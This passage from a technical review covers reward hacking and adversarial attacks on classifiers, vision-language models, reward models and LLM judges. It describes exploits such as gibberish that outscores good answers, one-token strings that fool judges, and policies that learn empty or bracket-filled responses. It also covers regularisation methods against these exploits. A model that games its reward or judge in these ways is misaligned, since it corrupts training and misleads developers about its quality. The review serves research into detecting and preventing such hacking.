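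Paiton and colleagues confirmed that the boundary is more curved in the directions that attacks use than in random ones. But in ordinary networks, its average curvature near an image tended to be negative, meaning that it bent away from the image. This is compatible with the earlier work on universal perturbations, which had selected for directions of shared positive curvature.

They also dispute the earlier curvature formulas. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) ranked directions using Hessians without dividing them by the length of the gradient. Doubling all of a network's scores then doubles the measured curvature, although the boundary stays where it was. The omission doesn't affect their 85% success rate, which they measured directly, but it gives images with steep scores too much influence on which directions count as curved.

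### Attacks through the directions a layer suppresses

*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, July 2026) seems at first to support the opposite conclusion. It examines the weight matrices inside three models that describe images in words. A weight matrix amplifies its input along its top singular vectors and nearly deletes it along the bottom ones. The paper's attack changes an image's pixels so that the activations entering selected matrices shift towards the bottom singular vectors, and most of the information they carry is lost.

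Each model described 100 images before and after the attack. On Qwen2.5-VL, the attack reduced a measure of how similar the two sets of answers were in meaning by 8% to 20% more than the strongest existing attack did. The difference was at most 7.5% on LLaVA-1.5 and at most 0.8% on Gemma 3. The attack did little damage when it instead steered Qwen2.5-VL's activations towards the top singular vectors.

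These results and the work on classifiers concern different matrices, so they don't conflict. A weight matrix inside the network can suppress a direction to which the earlier layers are very sensitive. The attack requires this sensitivity, because a barely visible change to the pixels has to move the activations a long way.

The explanation for the attack's effect is less well supported than the effect itself. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues attribute the large effect on Qwen2.5-VL to its having the highest proportion of nearly deleted directions. Their own counts contradict this, since the smallest singular value is below 0.001 in 24.9% of Qwen2.5-VL's matrices and 27.7% of LLaVA-1.5's, yet the attack gained much less on LLaVA-1.5. These figures also count matrices with at least one such direction, not the directions themselves.

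Pushing a reward model's activations into suppressed directions could hide information from the later layers. This could conceal a flaw that would otherwise have lowered a response's score, but it would not raise the score of a response without such a flaw.

### The same slope under different budgets

Whether concentrated sensitivity makes a network easier to attack depends on how the attacker's budget is defined. Suppose a score's gradient has length 1 in 10,000 dimensions. The gradient could have a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere, or it could have 0.01 in every entry. The table shows the largest first-order gain in each case under three kinds of budget.

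| Limit on the change | One large entry | 10,000 equal entries |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length of ε | ε | ε |
| ε for each coordinate | ε | 100ε |
| Sum of absolute changes of ε | ε | 0.01ε |

If the Euclidean size of the change is limited to ε, the best step follows the gradient and gains ε for both gradients. If each coordinate can change by at most ε, the attacker moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that increases the gain, for a total of ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. That sum is 1 for the concentrated gradient and 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 for the even one. If the sum of the absolute changes is limited instead, the attacker changes only the coordinate with the largest gradient entry, so the even gradient is safer.

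*Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (Wu and Li, 2024) uses the same pairing in its bounds. It matches a Euclidean attack with the sum of the Jacobian's squared entries, and a per-coordinate attack with the sum of its absolute entries. We therefore can't use a single sensitivity number to rank networks by vulnerability unless we also know which changes an attacker can make.

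Each of the two gradients in the table defines exactly one sensitive direction. The number of sensitive directions across inputs matters because it limits an attacker who must make the same change to every input. Suppose each input's gradient is one of k perpendicular unit vectors, all equally common. An attacker who can choose a different step of length ε for each input always gains ε. The best fixed step of that length gains only ε/√k on average, which for k = 100 is a tenth as much.

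### Does flattening the input landscape help?

If sensitivity causes vulnerability, training a network to be less sensitive should make it more robust. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) introduced a method called CURE, which penalises the curvature of the training loss L with respect to the input x. As *The Dark Side* (2022) writes it out, the penalty is

R = ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²,

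where h is a small step and z follows the loss gradient. If the gradient hardly changes over the step, R is close to zero. For small h, R is approximately h²‖Hz‖², with H the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input.

The 2018 paper reports that CURE made image classifiers significantly more robust, with results comparable to adversarial training. *The Dark Side* describes using CURE on networks that identify likely printing defects in chip designs, where it improved their resistance to attack with very little loss of accuracy.

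Low curvature helps partly because CURE penalises the curvature of the loss, which also penalises steep slopes in the underlying scores. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of p = 0.99, and that class's lead in score over the rival class falls by 10 points for each unit moved in the worst direction. The slope of the loss is only (1 − p) × 10 = 0.1, because the loss is already close to its minimum. But its curvature is p(1 − p) × 10² = 0.99, and after one unit the loss has risen from 0.01 to 5.4. A penalty on the curvature of a reward model's score would not penalise steep slopes in the same way, because a linear function has no curvature and can still be steep.

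Jacobian regularisation penalises the slopes of the outputs directly. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) reports that it made networks significantly more robust to random and adversarial changes, while keeping or improving their accuracy on clean images. But ordinary weight decay also lowers the Jacobian's norm. On handwritten digits, weight decay alone reduced the norm from 32.9 to 4.6, while accuracy went from 98.9% to 99.2%. The relevant comparison is therefore with a network that already has weight decay.

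Wu and Li give a theoretical reason why the penalty should work. To first order, the loss under attack is at most the ordinary loss plus a term that grows with the size of the Jacobian. In their experiments on handwritten digits, reducing the Jacobian's norms improved performance on both clean and attacked images. But the bound could be too strict, so they multiply the penalty by an adjustable factor, and the training objective is no longer guaranteed to bound the loss under attack.

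None of this evidence isolates curvature as the cause. Paiton and colleagues found flatter boundaries and much greater robustness in adversarially trained networks, but adversarial training also moves the boundaries further from the inputs. A cleaner test would vary only the curvature and hold slopes and margins fixed.

### From class boundaries to reward scores

Three differences limit how much of this carries over to reward models that score text.

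An image attack can change thousands of pixels by amounts that people don't notice, but text is discrete, so the smallest change is one token, and that change may alter the meaning. The reward head w is by construction a universal direction in the last hidden state, but an attacker still has to find words that move the hidden state along w. The closest textual equivalent of a universal perturbation would be a fixed phrase that raises the score of almost any response.

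A reward model's score also has no class boundary. An attack on a classifier succeeds only when it changes the label, so a large margin can protect a network with steep slopes. In reinforcement learning, any increase in the score is rewarded, and the policy can keep raising the score along a gentle slope for as long as the slope continues. Best-of-N is closer to classification because a bad response is selected once it outscores the best of the other N − 1, so the gap between their scores acts as a margin.

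Finally, a policy searches by sampling, usually under a limit on Kullback-Leibler divergence. Suppose the score is linear and the hidden states of the policy's responses follow a normal distribution. If the policy can shift the mean of this distribution but not change its shape, a divergence of K can raise the average score by at most √(2K) standard deviations of the score, or two standard deviations when K = 2. The divergence limits the Euclidean length of the shift, with each direction measured in units of how much responses vary along it. So for a given variance of the score, the number of sensitive directions doesn't affect how far the average score can rise.

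Sampling and gradient attacks also favour different directions. An attacker with access to the gradient can combine thousands of tiny changes in one step, even if no natural input has varied in that way. A policy learns only from the responses it produces, so it is likely to find a direction such as length or tone, where the reward changes moderately, long before it finds one where the reward changes much faster but its responses hardly vary.

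## What do searches for high-scoring bad responses reveal?

Because ordinary training rarely reaches the regions where the score changes fastest, several groups have deliberately searched for bad responses that score highly. Such a search needs only one way to raise the score, so we can't infer from a success how many ways exist. We learn more from whether an exploit still works after retraining and whether it works on a different reward model.

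### Setting one reward model against another

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a language model to write responses that one reward model scores highly and a second scores low. The method is called Adv-RM. If r₁ is the target's score and r₂ the second model's, the attacker earns

r₁ − λr₂,

with λ between 8 and 12. It earns this only if r₁ is above the target's average score for ordinary responses to the same prompt. The second reward model stands in for true quality, so nobody has to judge responses during the search.

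In the first test, a reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the true reward. Two smaller reward models were trained on its preferences and differed only in the random seed that set the order of the data. An attack succeeded if the reward model under attack scored the response above average while the true reward was almost two standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 test prompts. Swapping words for synonyms never worked, and a policy trained for three times the optimal number of steps succeeded on only 1.3% of prompts. That policy often still wrote good responses, with quirks such as too much formatting.

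The two smaller models had learned from the same pairs, so their disagreements must come from something the pairs did not determine. This is fairly direct evidence that real reward models have undetermined directions and that a language model can find them.

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three leading reward models. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the target model scored the attack response higher than the alternative but a judge considered it worse.

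| Target | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79 | 76 | 82 |

Each reward model had a different flaw. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the largest model to responses without punctuation. None of these flaws is on the usual list of stylistic biases, such as length and confident tone.

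### Retraining on the finds

The attacks succeed so often that the responses they produce can serve as training data without further human labels. Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 attack responses with better-than-average ordinary ones, marked the ordinary response as preferred, and trained a new reward model from scratch on the enlarged dataset. They then attacked the new model and repeated the procedure, and after two rounds the attack no longer worked.

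Policies trained against the resulting reward model stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training. In the test with a known true reward, their best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that quality declined later. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224.

If thousands of undetermined directions were equally exploitable, two rounds should not have been enough. In the earlier example, a randomly initialised reward head trained on 1,000 pairs kept a slope of 0.87 along its steepest undetermined direction. Another 1,000 pairs would reduce that slope only to 0.72, and 1,000 more to 0.52. Pairs that resemble each other would reduce it even less. Bukharin and colleagues suspect their attack responses are not very diverse, because adding more than about 1,000 of them made the final policy worse.

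The quick repair therefore suggests that Adv-RM's exploits use only a few directions. But the attacker could have missed others, because it starts as an ordinary language model and tends to write recognisable language, which is a tiny fraction of the text a reward model can score.

### Gibberish that outscores good answers

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) search for high-scoring responses outside recognisable language. In their method, TOMPA, a fixed scrambling step turns the attacker's output into meaningless text before the reward model scores it. Reinforcement learning then trains the attacker on that score alone, without a second reward model, access to the target's weights or a Kullback-Leibler penalty.

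They used two kinds of scrambling to attack two reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one built on Llama and one on Qwen. The Llama version ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The table gives mean scores over 100 prompts, with eight responses per prompt for everything except the GPT-5 answers. Brackets show the percentage of responses that outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

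| Text | Llama version | Qwen version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.4 (0%) | −7.9 (1%) |
| TOMPA, first scrambling | 33.6 (97.6%) | 16.9 (97.9%) |
| TOMPA, second scrambling | 43.8 (100%) | 14.8 (92.9%) |

Unfamiliarity alone doesn't produce a high score. Random tokens scored badly, and so did the scrambled text before training; the second scrambling averaged −18.2 on the Llama version. The attacker had to find particular patterns, and no combination of length, confidence and flattery describes them.

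Good answers also score far below the reward head's maximum. Llama models rescale the last hidden state to a fixed length, so if the head adds no constant, the score is proportional to the cosine between that state and the head's weights. A cosine can't exceed 1, and gibberish reached a score of 43.8, so the average cosine for GPT-5's answers can be at most 0.4. The preference pairs probably contain little information about what should score higher than good answers.

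The score rose unevenly as the gibberish got longer. When Zhang and colleagues cut off responses from the first scrambling at 1,792 tokens, the Llama version scored them about 7 on average. With the last 256 tokens included, the average jumped above 30. They attribute this to length, but cutting the responses also removes their endings, which may matter more. Removing 256 tokens from the middle instead would help separate the two explanations. Either way, slopes measured on the shorter text would probably not predict the jump, so a count of sensitive directions around ordinary responses could miss this weakness.

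An earlier search, reported in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), found almost nothing. It used gradients to choose token swaps that raised the score of Starling 7B-alpha, an older reward model. A policy that produced the best result 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points on average, yet it would diverge from the original policy by 13.35 nats because that result was so improbable. For a linear score with normally distributed responses, the same divergence could raise the mean by 5.2 standard deviations. Starling may be harder to exploit, but TOMPA also used a trained attacker and allowed responses of up to 2,048 tokens instead of 133. *Catastrophic Goodhart* notes that stronger methods might find more, so a failed search is weak evidence that a reward model is safe.

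Ordinary training still has some protection, because a policy that starts from fluent text will almost never sample this kind of gibberish. When researchers trained a Llama policy against the same Skywork model with a length penalty, it became overconfident rather than incoherent. TOMPA shows how the reward model scores text far from normal, but not how soon an ordinary policy would start producing such text.

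### Do exploits transfer between reward models?

If a response fools several reward models, the models are probably sensitive to the same direction, perhaps because they were trained on similar preference data or started from the same pretrained network. If it fools only one, the direction is more likely to be an accident of that model's training. Researchers reasoned the same way about perturbations that fooled several image classifiers.

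Bukharin and colleagues report that attacks transferred weakly when the Skywork model was involved and not at all between the two Nemotron models. However, Adv-RM selects responses that a second reward model scores low. For the attacks on the Skywork model and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, that second model was the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron, so those attacks could hardly have transferred to it. The transfer results for attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model are better evidence of accidental flaws, because those attacks used a different, in-house reward model as the second model. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can't find flaws that both of its reward models share.

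TOMPA has no such bias, since each attacker is trained against only one reward model. But Zhang and colleagues don't report scoring the gibberish found for one model with the other, so we don't know whether the two models, though both vulnerable, are vulnerable to the same text.

Reward models agree only partly, even on short, meaningful answers. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* had ten of them score more than 7,000 people, things and concepts as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. The average rank correlation between two models (Kendall's τ) was 0.55, so they put about 78% of pairs in the same order. In a separate test on one-token answers, models with similar benchmark ranks agreed more, and sharing a pretrained network increased agreement slightly further. Most of the ten share some quirks, such as giving higher scores to more frequent words.

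Language models used as judges share more obvious weaknesses. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gave them responses with no real content, such as a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. One such phrase fooled two open models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, in 60% to 90% of cases. Specialised reward models were less vulnerable, but not immune.

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) searched for more such strings and directly tested whether they transferred between models. Strings found with a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge also worked on a 70-billion-parameter reward model, raising the share of bad responses it rated at least 4 out of 5 from 38% to 81%. Both models belong to the Llama family, so the shared weakness may come from pretraining. On another judge, Omni-Judge, most of the transfer depended on formatting markers and similar artefacts. Filtering out strings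 that contained them cut the success rate from 30% to 1%.

A repair for one exploit can also work on others. When Li and colleagues trained small policies against a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policies learned to give empty responses, which the judge often approved. Fine-tuning the judge on strings from the search, along with realistic wrong answers, cut these false approvals from 11,594 to 74 over 20 runs. The same fix worked on exploits that look quite different, just as HARVE's edits for legal flaws also helped with answers to the wrong question. The judge may have learned only to reject any response without a solution, but that would also mean that many exploits share a cause.

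### Equally good responses with different scores

The first errors that a normal policy encounters involve text much closer to ordinary writing. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies one kind, called oversensitivity, in which a reward model gives different scores to equally good responses. In one example, the prompt is a request for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah are both correct, but an early Skywork model scored them −1.3 and −19.3. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, scored −18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

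They separate two abilities, with ε as the largest difference in score that counts as a tie:

- Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two responses scores more than ε higher.
- Specificity is the probability that two equally good responses score within ε of each other.

On prompts with several correct answers, and with ε set to 10% of the spread of scores for each prompt, four reward models had a discriminative ability of 93% to 99% but a specificity of only 35% to 45%.

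A continuous score almost never gives exact ties, so low specificity is not alarming by itself. It becomes a problem if a policy can learn to exploit the score differences. In the paper's theoretical example, a reward model that ranks every better response above every worse one has a specificity of only 19% when ε is a tenth of the gap between quality levels.

To test this, Viswanathan and colleagues trained reward models on data with a planted bias. 80% or 90% of the pairs rewarded following instructions, and the rest compared equally correct responses and rewarded hedging words such as "possibly". With 20% hedging pairs, the policy learned the task at first, then hedged more and more while its accuracy fell. With 10%, accuracy also fell, but less sharply. The experiment shows that a policy can exploit differences between equally good responses even when most of the training signal is sound,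 but not how much of the hacking of ordinary reward models has this cause.

Their remedy is to group scores into levels. They score each response several times with a random 2% of the network's activations switched off, which gives an estimate of the noise. Responses whose scores probably differ by less than a chosen amount go into the same group, and the group's rank replaces the score. Specificity rose for all four reward models, at some cost:

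| Reward model | Specificity | Discriminative ability |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 42% → 53% | 99% → 97% |
| Skywork V2 | 45% → 50% | 98% → 96% |
| GRM | 41% → 79% | 97% → 83% |
| ArmoRM | 35% → 56% | 93% → 85% |

In the planted-bias experiment, policies trained on grouped scores hedged less and kept their accuracy on the task. With the four existing reward models, grouping improved 10 of 24 comparisons by more than one standard deviation and worsened none by that much. That threshold is lenient with only three runs per setting. For Skywork V2, one failed run lowered the average MATH score from 51.6 to 33.4, but this didn't count as a loss because the standard deviation was so large.

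A single sensitive direction is enough to make a reward model oversensitive. For example, the model might score two equally accurate responses differently only because one is longer. Specificity depends on how much the score varies among equally good responses, not on how many directions produce that variation. Similarly, the loss from best-of-N depended on the error variance.

Grouping also makes derivatives a poor way to count sensitive directions. A tiny change to a response usually leaves it in the same group, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and a gradient-based count would find no sensitive directions, even though the grouped score still distinguishes good responses from bad ones. Grouping doesn't remove large errors either. For Skywork V2, it treats differences below 10 points as ties, but TOMPA's gibberish beat GPT-5's answers by 16 and 26 points on average on the Llama version,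 so it would probably still end up in a higher group.

### The closest thing to a spectrum

Adv-RM, TOMPA and the work on oversensitivity do not include a spectrum of the score's gradients or curvature. Li and colleagues come closest, having recorded how each successful string shifted the last hidden state of three judges and applied principal component analysis to the shifts. The first component accounted for 40%, 60% and 44% of the variance. The participation ratio can't exceed one divided by the square of the largest share, so it is at most about 6, 3 and 5 for the three judges.

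These small numbers describe how successful attacks move the hidden state rather than what the verdict is sensitive to. A judge's yes-or-no verdict depends on one direction in that state, just as a score depends on the reward head. The cosine between the average shift and this direction was between −0.08 and −0.18, so at least 96% of the average shift's squared length was in directions that don't affect the verdict. The negative sign is expected, because Li and colleagues included only strings that had changed a "no" to a "yes".

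For a proper measurement, researchers could compute the score's gradients at an earlier layer for ordinary answers, for the responses Adv-RM found and for TOMPA's gibberish, then check whether the leading directions coincide. If they do, developers could use the spectrum from ordinary text as a warning of exploits far from that text. Otherwise, they would have to find the exploits first.

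## Does a sharp peak in the reward mean that it is being exploited?

A developer who hasn't found a reward model's exploits in advance might still notice one while the policy is learning it. One possible sign is a sharp peak in the expected score J (the average score of the policy's responses), where small changes to the policy's weights lower J a lot. Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacking often corresponds to sharp peaks, so training should steer the policy towards flat ones.

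### From a flat peak to an accurate score

Ideally, the policy would maximise its score minus a multiple of the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's current responses. Measuring that loss would require new comparisons from annotators throughout training. Ackermann and colleagues instead penalise a quantity they can compute, the squared length of the gradient of J in the policy's weights φ:

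J(φ) − γ‖∇J(φ)‖².

They call this gradient regularisation. Their argument that it keeps the reward model accurate has three steps:

1. A small gradient means that J changes slowly nearby, so the penalty favours flat maxima. A maximum counts as flat if no change to the weights of length E or less lowers J by more than a small amount L̂.
2. At a flat maximum, the score rarely changes steeply between similar responses (Proposition 3.3).
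3. Steep changes between similar responses are errors, which raise the Bradley-Terry loss (Proposition 3.4).

The second step builds on work by Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, on simulated robots whose actions are continuous quantities. They argue that if the expected reward stays constant while the weights move within some radius, it also stays constant when the robot's actions shift slightly. Ackermann and colleagues allow J to fall by L̂ and treat a response as a point in space, which the policy chooses by adding Gaussian noise Z to a mean. They also assume that the slope of the score changes by at most β per unit of distance. If the mean response can shift by a distance D without lowering J by more than L̂, the slope of the score at the mean response is at most

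G = L̂/D + βD/2 + β·E‖Z‖,

where E‖Z‖ is the average length of the noise. Now take two responses that are at most δ apart and whose scores differ by more than K. If K/δ is larger than G, the probability of sampling such a pair is at most 2P(‖Z‖ > r), with r = (K/δ − G)/β.

For example, if responses vary in one dimension with a standard deviation of 0.1, and β = 0.5, D = 0.2 and L̂ = 0.01, then G is 0.14. If two responses within 0.5 of each other differ in score by more than 0.25, the slope between them must be at least 0.5. At least one of them would then have to lie more than seven standard deviations from the mean, so the policy will almost never produce such a pair. At a sharper peak, with L̂ = 0.2, G rises to 1.09 and the guarantee no longer holds.

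The third step assumes that the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. The true rewards of two responses at most δ apart then differ by no more than Lδ. If P is the probability of a pair whose scores differ by more than K, with K larger than Lδ, then

excess loss ≥ 2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² P.

The excess loss is the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss minus the loss that the true reward would have. With K = 2 and Lδ = 0.5, the reward model assigns one response at least an 88% probability of being better, when the true probability is between 38% and 62%. If a tenth of all pairs are like this, the excess loss is at least 0.013, which is small compared with the loss of 0.69 from assigning 50% to every pair.

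### What the argument leaves open

Proposition 3.4 gives only a lower bound on the loss. Removing the steep pairs removes one source of error, but the score can still be wrong in regions where it is flat. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could even cause reward hacking if a reward model has such regions.

A maximum that is flat in the weights also isn't guaranteed to be flat in the responses. The proof shows that moving the weights by E shifts the mean response by *at most* a certain distance, but the guarantee would hold only if the weights could shift it that far in every direction. Suppose one weight changes accuracy by 10 per unit and another changes length by 0.01 per unit. With E = 0.1, the formula allows a D of up to 1, but the weights can change length by only 0.001. The score could therefore still change sharply with length, even though the maximum is flat in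 the weights.

The theory also needs a distance between responses, which is hard to define for text. Ackermann and colleagues suggest a distance that reflects meaning, perhaps in the policy's hidden states. They also acknowledge that in mathematics the true reward may not change gradually. One wrong digit can make a correct answer worthless, so a score that drops sharply there is accurate.

### What the penalty does to a training step

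At an exact maximum the gradient is zero, whether the peak is sharp or flat. The penalty can therefore only tell peaks apart on the way up, or because noisy training keeps pushing the weights off the top. To see its effect on the way up, let g be the gradient of J and H the Hessian of J in the policy's weights. The penalty changes the training step from g to

g − γHg,

if we absorb a constant factor into γ. On a straight slope H is zero and the penalty does nothing. If a policy gains a steady 0.1 points for every ten words of padding, gradient regularisation doesn't directly discourage padding.

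Now suppose the policy takes a shortcut with probability p = σ(φ), and the shortcut adds 10 points to the score. The slope of J is 10p(1 − p), and its curvature is 10p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). The curvature is positive while p is below one half and negative above it, so the penalty first slows the spread of the shortcut and then speeds it up. The calculation is the same if the 10 points come from a better way of solving the problem, so the penalty would affect that improvement in the same way as an exploit. It helps to the extent that exploits raise the score more abruptly than real improvements do.

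The method Ackermann and colleagues ran differs from this formula. They estimate Hg by computing the gradient, moving the weights slightly along it, and computing the gradient again. To save time, they compute the second gradient on the responses they already sampled, without accounting for how the move changes each response's probability. In the shortcut example, the correction then vanishes, because the remaining terms average to zero when scores are measured relative to their mean. The correction need not vanish in a language model, but *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026), which describes a related method, argues that the same terms nearly cancel there too under a common approximation.

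In a test on summaries, reusing the responses gave a win rate of 58.4% at the best penalty strength. Correcting for the changed probabilities gave 54.6%, and sampling new responses, which is closest to the theory, gave 53.0%. These are single runs, so the order could be due to chance. The gains from gradient regularisation may still be real, but they support the three-step argument less strongly than they would if the experiments had used the exact penalty.

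### Sharpness and reward error in summarisation

To test whether sharpness and reward error are correlated, Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. They used an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model as a stand-in for the true reward, labelled preference pairs with it, and trained a separate reward model on those pairs. While training the policy, they tracked the length of the gradient of J, the sharpness of J, and the trained reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's current responses.

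The run used reference resets, which make the current policy the new starting point for the Kullback-Leibler penalty, by default every 200 steps. After each reset, the gradient grew and the score rose quickly. Once the score levelled off, the gradient, the sharpness and the loss declined.

All three could decline together without sharpness causing the error. Right after a reset, the penalty is zero and the policy changes fast. Later, the penalty slows it down. Any quantity that depends on how fast the policy is changing would show the same cycle.

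The sharpness measure is also crude. It is the largest drop in J among 32 random changes to the weights, so it can't count sharp directions. A random change is spread thinly over all directions, so one direction with a curvature of −1,000 lowers J by about as much on average as 1,000 directions with a curvature of −1. The estimates are also noisy, and the worst of 32 noisy values lies about two standard deviations beyond the average, so the measured sharpness can fall just because the policy's scores become less variable. Like the sharpness of a training loss, the measure changes when one rescales the network's weights.

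Reference resets did improve the summaries. The table shows how often the stand-in for the true reward ranked the policy's summary above a reference summary.

| Policy | Fixed penalty | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

In theory, resets are equivalent to weakening the penalty. With penalty strength β and starting policy π₁, the optimal policy is proportional to π₁·exp(r/β). Repeating the optimisation for k rounds, each starting from the previous optimum, gives a policy proportional to π₁·exp(kr/β), the same as one round with strength β/k. In practice, a policy with resets and one with a correspondingly weaker penalty reached similar scores, but the policy with resets had a clearly higher true reward. Gradually weakening the penalty recovered only part of the benefit.

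Ackermann and colleagues credit flatter regions for the advantage of resets. But when comparing resets with a gradually weakened penalty, they give another reason, which is that each reset anchors the policy to a region where the reward model had already become accurate. This anchoring could help even if flatness played no part.

Varying the strength of gradient regularisation gives more direct evidence. With a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, a stronger penalty led to a lower Bradley-Terry loss, and the strongest pushed the loss below its value at the start of training, which would not happen if the policy had merely stayed near its starting point. But the policy might have started writing pairs of summaries that were easier to tell apart, which would lower the loss without making the score more accurate on hard cases.

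### Win rates and judged mathematics

Ackermann and colleagues then compared gradient regularisation with the usual penalty on two other tasks, using Qwen 2.5 models for all policies. The first, AlpacaFarm, contains open-ended instructions, and the win rate is the share of responses that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred to a reference response. The second, GSM8K, contains grade-school word problems, and the reward came from either a rule that checks the final answer or a 1.5-billion-parameter language model acting as judge.

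| Task and policy | No regularisation | Kullback-Leibler penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm win rate, 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K accuracy with judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy with rule, 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The judge's row shows the clearest case of hacking. The policy solved 37.5% of problems before training and 1.9% after training without regularisation, even though the judge could see the correct answer. In a run with a smaller policy, the responses filled with brackets and invented HTML tags that the judge rewarded. Gradient regularisation prevented the collapse, but accuracy was still eight points lower than the same method reached with the rule.

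The rule left much less to exploit, yet gradient regularisation still raised accuracy on MATH, a harder set of problems, from 54.8% to 57.6%. The rule also gave some reward for correct formatting, and the regularised policies optimised less for it. Without regularisation, the policy slowly got worse at hard questions after the first 250 steps, which Ackermann and colleagues regard as a kind of reward hacking. That stretches the term, because the rule mostly rewarded correct answers. At least some of the benefit probably comes from steadier training and would also appear with a perfect reward.

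Gradient regularisation's lead over the Kullback-Leibler penalty is less certain than its lead over no regularisation. At 3 billion parameters, Ackermann and colleagues tried only two strengths of the penalty, versus five for the smaller policies, and on GSM8K they didn't tune it. When they repeated the whole AlpacaFarm procedure three times at 1.5 billion parameters, gradient regularisation won each time, but by only 1.6 to 3.2 points. With the most accurate of the three reward models, reference resets did best. GPT-4.1 Nano also supplied the preferences for training the reward models, so the win rates measure agreement with that model, not with people.

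A sudden increase in the gradient's length is a reason to read some of the policy's responses, but it isn't enough to conclude that the policy is hacking. In the run with the judge, the length increased as hacking began, but it also spiked after every reference reset in runs that ended with better summaries. Training already computes the gradient, so monitoring its length takes almost no extra compute.

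### Sharp peaks in a correct reward

Lee and Yoon give an example of a sharp peak without exploitation. An agent has to reach a goal on a map with two obstacles. When trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, the agent took the shortest path, through the narrow gap between the obstacles, where a small error causes a collision. When they added sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which computes each update at nearby weights where the loss is close to its worst, the agent kept a safer distance from the obstacles. The reward was correct in both cases, and the short path was better as long as nothing disturbed the agent.

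Flatness made the simulated robots much more robust. For a running robot called HalfCheetah, SAM reduced the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian from 15,193 to 276. Noise in the robot's actions cut the ordinary policy's reward from 4,758 to 1,469, and the flatter policy's reward from 6,523 to 4,949. These results support the link between flatness with respect to the weights and robustness to noise in the actions, but they don't show whether a reward is accurate.

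A correct reward can also make a language model's own distribution too sharp. In *Flat-RLVR*, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose a policy finds two correct solutions to a problem with probabilities of 20% and 10%, and training changes these to 60% and 1%. The policy is now more accurate, but it has almost lost the second solution. Kim and colleagues prove that SAM limits this growing imbalance if its correction outweighs the terms their approximation leaves out. In their experiments, the benefit was a greater variety of correct answers rather than less hacking. SAM raised the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is right and kept single-attempt accuracy about the same.

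Image generators provide some independent evidence that sharpness and hacking are related. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, trained Stable Diffusion against the reward model HPSv2 and measured how far the score fell when they changed an image slightly in the direction that lowered it most. For a small change, this drop measures the slope of the score with respect to the image, not the curvature of J with respect to the weights. During training, the drop had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore, an independent measure of preference, and −0.67 with another such measure. Such correlations can arise simply because both quantities change as training goes on.

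Their intervention is more informative. It computes each update from a slightly worsened image and slightly worsened weights, which rewards the generator only for gains that survive small changes. With one fine-tuning method, AlignProp, ordinary training had lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21 on one benchmark, and adding the intervention raised it to 21.53. But the score on a newer version of the training reward also rose, from 24.93 to 32.02. We wouldn't expect such a large gain if the intervention had only prevented hacking, so it probably also made the optimisation more effective.

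### Exploits that survive small changes

Evolution strategies train a policy without gradients. They add random noise to the weights many times, score each resulting policy and move the weights towards the better ones. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) gives the objective as the average reward under Gaussian changes to the weights. For small noise of size s, that average is approximately

J + (s²/2) · (sum of the eigenvalues of H).

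At a peak the eigenvalues are negative, so the second term lowers sharp peaks more than flat ones. With s = 0.03, a peak of height 10 whose eigenvalues add up to −4,000 has a value of 8.2, while one of height 9 whose eigenvalues add up to −100 has a value of almost 9.

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) report that such training was less susceptible to reward hacking than reinforcement learning. A commenter on the LessWrong post *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies* doubts that this would hold in general. The commenter argues that whether a strategy counts as reward hacking depends on what the developer intended, so there is no reason for hacking to be more brittle than other strategies when the weights change. The commenter suggests comparing the reward around solutions that hack with the reward around other solutions.

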